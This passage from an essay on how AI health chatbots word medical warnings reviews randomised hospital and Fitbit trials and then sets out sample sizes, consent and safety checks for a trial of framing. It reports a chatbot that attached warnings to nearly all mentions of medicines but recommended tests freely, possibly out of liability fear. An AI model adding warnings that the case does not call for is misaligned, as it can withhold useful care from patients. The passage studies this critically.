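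Everyone in the study had already come to hospital, so the study doesn't show what people would do with the advice at home. Meer and colleagues argue that hospital patients are probably sicker than home users, which would make the hospital a harder test. This is a reasonable argument about the quality of the advice, but a patient who gets bad advice in a hospital still sees a doctor that day. Only about 11% of the centre's patients during the study period took part, partly because recruitment was limited to the daytime. Meer runs the company that makes the symptom checker, although independent researchers conducted the trial and analysed the data.

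Researchers could use the same kind of review in a trial of framing. Doctors would judge the right level of care without knowing which reply the person had read, and health records would show whether the person got that care.

### A chatbot before the hospital visit

The strongest evidence that access to an AI assistant changes people's actual care comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues gave randomly selected patients there a chatbot to use before their appointments (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026).

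The researchers first split the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment into an "exposed" group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. Patients made 12,498 online appointments with the exposed doctors, and a random half of these came with a link to the chatbot. Patients of the unexposed doctors got no link. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors, so patients with and without the chatbot saw the same doctors. People booked about 25 hours ahead on average, which left them time to use the chatbot.

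They used it before 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits in the group with access. Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It recommended testing without any caution in 94.5% of its mentions, but attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself, mentioning medication in 58.9% of its replies, while patients mentioned it in only 11.4% of their messages. Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recommended tests much more freely than medicines when given the same opening messages.

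Patients' care changed in the same direction:

| Outcome | Average across visits | Effect of offering access | Estimated effect on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Total spending didn't clearly change. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, which suggests that patients brought the chatbot's advice into the consultation. Of the users who responded to a survey, 80.6% said they had told their doctor about it.

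The last column follows from the take-up. In every 100 visits with access, patients used the chatbot before only about 17. If the other 83 were unaffected, those 17 must account for the whole drop of 4.6 prescriptions:

4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

The same sum for tests gives 2.7 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 16.

This calculation assumes that the two groups were alike before the offer, which random assignment makes likely. It also assumes that the group without a link did not use the chatbot, and that one patient's use did not change another patient's care. Chen and colleagues found no sign of such spillovers when they compared patients without access who saw exposed doctors with those who saw unexposed doctors.

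Finally, the offer must have had no effect on people who ignored the link. That could be wrong if, for example, the hospital's message prompted some of them to ask another chatbot. If the message alone cut prescriptions by 1 point among non-users, the effect on users would be about 22 points. Even if all the assumptions hold, the 27-point estimate applies only to people who would use a chatbot when a hospital offers one.

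The experiment supports part of the case for fewer warnings, because it shows that an assistant's caution can make medical care more cautious too. It is unclear whether this did harm. Hospitals in China are known to overprescribe, so some patients may have avoided drugs they didn't need, and nobody judged whether the extra tests were useful. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of liability, and note that OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. That makes the explanation plausible, but the caution could have another cause, since a careful doctor might also suggest a test before a drug.

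The researchers randomised access to the chatbot, not its framing. Patients with access got medical information, practice at describing their symptoms and cautious advice all at once, so the results don't show how much any wording mattered. They had all already booked an appointment. Access made no difference to whether they turned up, but this is weak evidence about people who are still deciding whether to ring a doctor.

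Chen and colleagues also surveyed patients and found that access lowered their stated intention to follow the doctor's advice. Among patients who answered, 84.5% of those with access said they intended to follow it fully, compared with 90% of the others. But hospital records showed no clear difference between the groups in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. This differs from most studies of the intention–behaviour gap, which find that people do less than they said they would.

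The survey results may also be misleading because few people responded. The response rate was 13% of visits overall. By the published counts, it was about 11% for visits with access to the chatbot and 13.5% for visits to the same doctors without it. Of the chatbot users who responded, 84% rated it very helpful, although patients with access were slightly less satisfied with their visit.

### A trial of framing

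To test the three views about warnings, researchers would have to randomise the wording itself. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) show that something similar is practical by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit users in the US to one of five versions of a Google assistant that discussed their symptoms and listed possible causes. The four versions designed to draw out more information gave more accurate lists than the one that let users lead the conversation.

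The researchers' follow-up wouldn't work for a study of help-seeking. At the end of the chat, and again two weeks later if necessary, they asked people for any diagnosis they had received from a health professional. They obtained one for 1,228 people, or 9%. People who had stayed at home had no diagnosis to report, so they couldn't be told apart from people who had seen a doctor but ignored the question.

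A trial of framing could work like this:

1. The assistant asks its questions and settles the facts, including the urgency, the possible causes, the odds, the next step and the signs that would change the advice.
2. A computer assigns the person to a framing at random, and the assistant writes its reply from those facts.
3. Doctors check a sample of replies from each group for errors and omissions.
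4. Researchers follow everyone they assigned, including those who closed the chat after the first line.

Researchers should settle the facts in each reply before giving the model a framing, because a model instructed to write a calm reply might also rate the case as less urgent. Each person should get the same framing in later chats, since many people ask again when they dislike an answer.

For alarm symptoms such as the 56-year-old's bleeding, one group could read about the danger first and the other about the next step first. Testing the case for warning less would require different participants, such as people with an ordinary headache who can safely stay at home. Some would get a long list of serious causes, and others a short reply with the signs that mean they should see a doctor. Researchers would compare needless visits and distress, then follow the same people for long enough to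 see whether the long list made them less likely to act on a later, correct warning. The results could replace the invented figure used earlier for the harm done by a false alarm.

### How many people the trial needs

Take a trial among people whom an assistant advises to go to an emergency department. Suppose 42% go after the usual wording, which is the rate for NHS 111 callers in London, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real, which gives the 1.96 below, and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one, which gives the 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is

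(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.42 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.42)² ≈ 605

The two groups need about 1,210 people in total. Assuming 3.9% of conversations lead to emergency advice, the researchers would have to start with about 31,000 conversations, each with a different person.

An 8-point rise would be a large effect for wording alone. In the UK follow-up trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised reported adherence by about 4 points. Detecting a rise from 42% to 46% would require about 2,400 people in each group and about 124,000 conversations in total, roughly four times as many as an 8-point rise would require.

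Even the larger trial might not show which framing was safer. If 1% of people missed an emergency with one framing and 2% with the other, the researchers would expect about 6 and 12 cases in groups of 605, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 2,300 people per group to detect it reliably. To detect a smaller difference, they would have to combine several trials.

### People who don't reply

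Non-response biases the comparison most when it depends on both the framing and what people did. Suppose 270 of the 600 people in each group (45%) go to an emergency department, so the framing has no effect. In the first group, half of those who went and half of those who stayed at home answer the survey, giving the correct figure of 45%. In the second group, the stronger warning has left people embarrassed about staying at home. Half of those who went still answer (135), but only 30% of those who stayed at home do (99). Attendance in that group then appears to be 58%, so the stronger warning seems to have raised it by 13 points even though it had no effect.

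Breda and colleagues compared people who reported a diagnosis with the rest and found little difference in age, gender or type of illness. Such comparisons are worthwhile, but they can't detect differences in something the researchers didn't measure, such as fear.

Linked records avoid much of this problem if people agree to the linkage before they learn which reply they will get. The researchers can then compare the records of people who answered the survey with those of people who didn't. They could also phone a random sample of 100 people who didn't answer and try hard to reach them all, which would be more informative than another thousand survey replies from people who respond readily.

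The survey itself may change what people do. Conner and Norman cite a study in which asking people how much they would regret missing cervical screening strengthened the link between their intentions and attendance. Researchers should therefore ask only a randomly chosen part of each framing group about their intentions, so that they can see whether the questions had an effect.

### Consent, privacy and stopping early

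People could consent to the research when they set up the assistant, so that nobody with chest pain has to read a consent form before getting advice. On the form, researchers would explain that they vary the wording of accurate advice and compare what people do next, and would ask separately for permission to link health records. They needn't say which wording they expect to work, because that could change how people respond, but they should explain this afterwards. Anyone who refuses should get the same quality of advice.

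People who agree to take part may be less anxious than those who refuse, or may trust technology more. Breda and colleagues enrolled 40,000 people, but only 13,917 completed a conversation. Comparing the framings within such a group would still be fair, but the results might not apply to people who avoid both doctors and studies.

Conversations about symptoms are sensitive, and removing names may not make them anonymous, because a detail such as "I'm the only vet on the island" could identify someone. Breda and colleagues are sharing de-identified conversations only with qualified researchers, and are withholding raw data from wearable devices because they couldn't fully anonymise some of it. In a framing trial, an independent body could match each person's code to their health records and give the researchers only the framing, the urgency and the outcomes, without telling the AI company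 who went to hospital or showing the hospital the conversations.

An independent safety committee should see the results during the trial. It would quickly review every death or serious illness in someone who had stayed at home, and could drop a framing that seemed to cause harm. Stopping the trial because one framing looks better should require stronger evidence than dropping one for harm. If the committee checked the results five times with the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive would rise to about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold.

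Some safety problems need action before a committee can review them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE assistant on patients before their clinic visits, and a human supervisor recorded any safety interruptions straight after each conversation. A framing trial with tens of thousands of conversations would need automatic checks as well. If someone with light bleeding writes that it has become heavy, the assistant should abandon the assigned framing and tell them to go to A&E.

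The researchers also must not give any group false or misleading advice. People who read "this is almost certainly piles" would risk a late cancer diagnosis, and the trial can answer its question without such a group. If they then went to the doctor less often, the trial would only have shown that people believe false reassurance. The reassuring reply to the 56-year-old is also unsuitable, because it can mislead hurried readers. Researchers can fairly randomise people to the cancer-first or test-first reply because both explain the danger and the test, and doctors don't yet know which reply gets more people tested.
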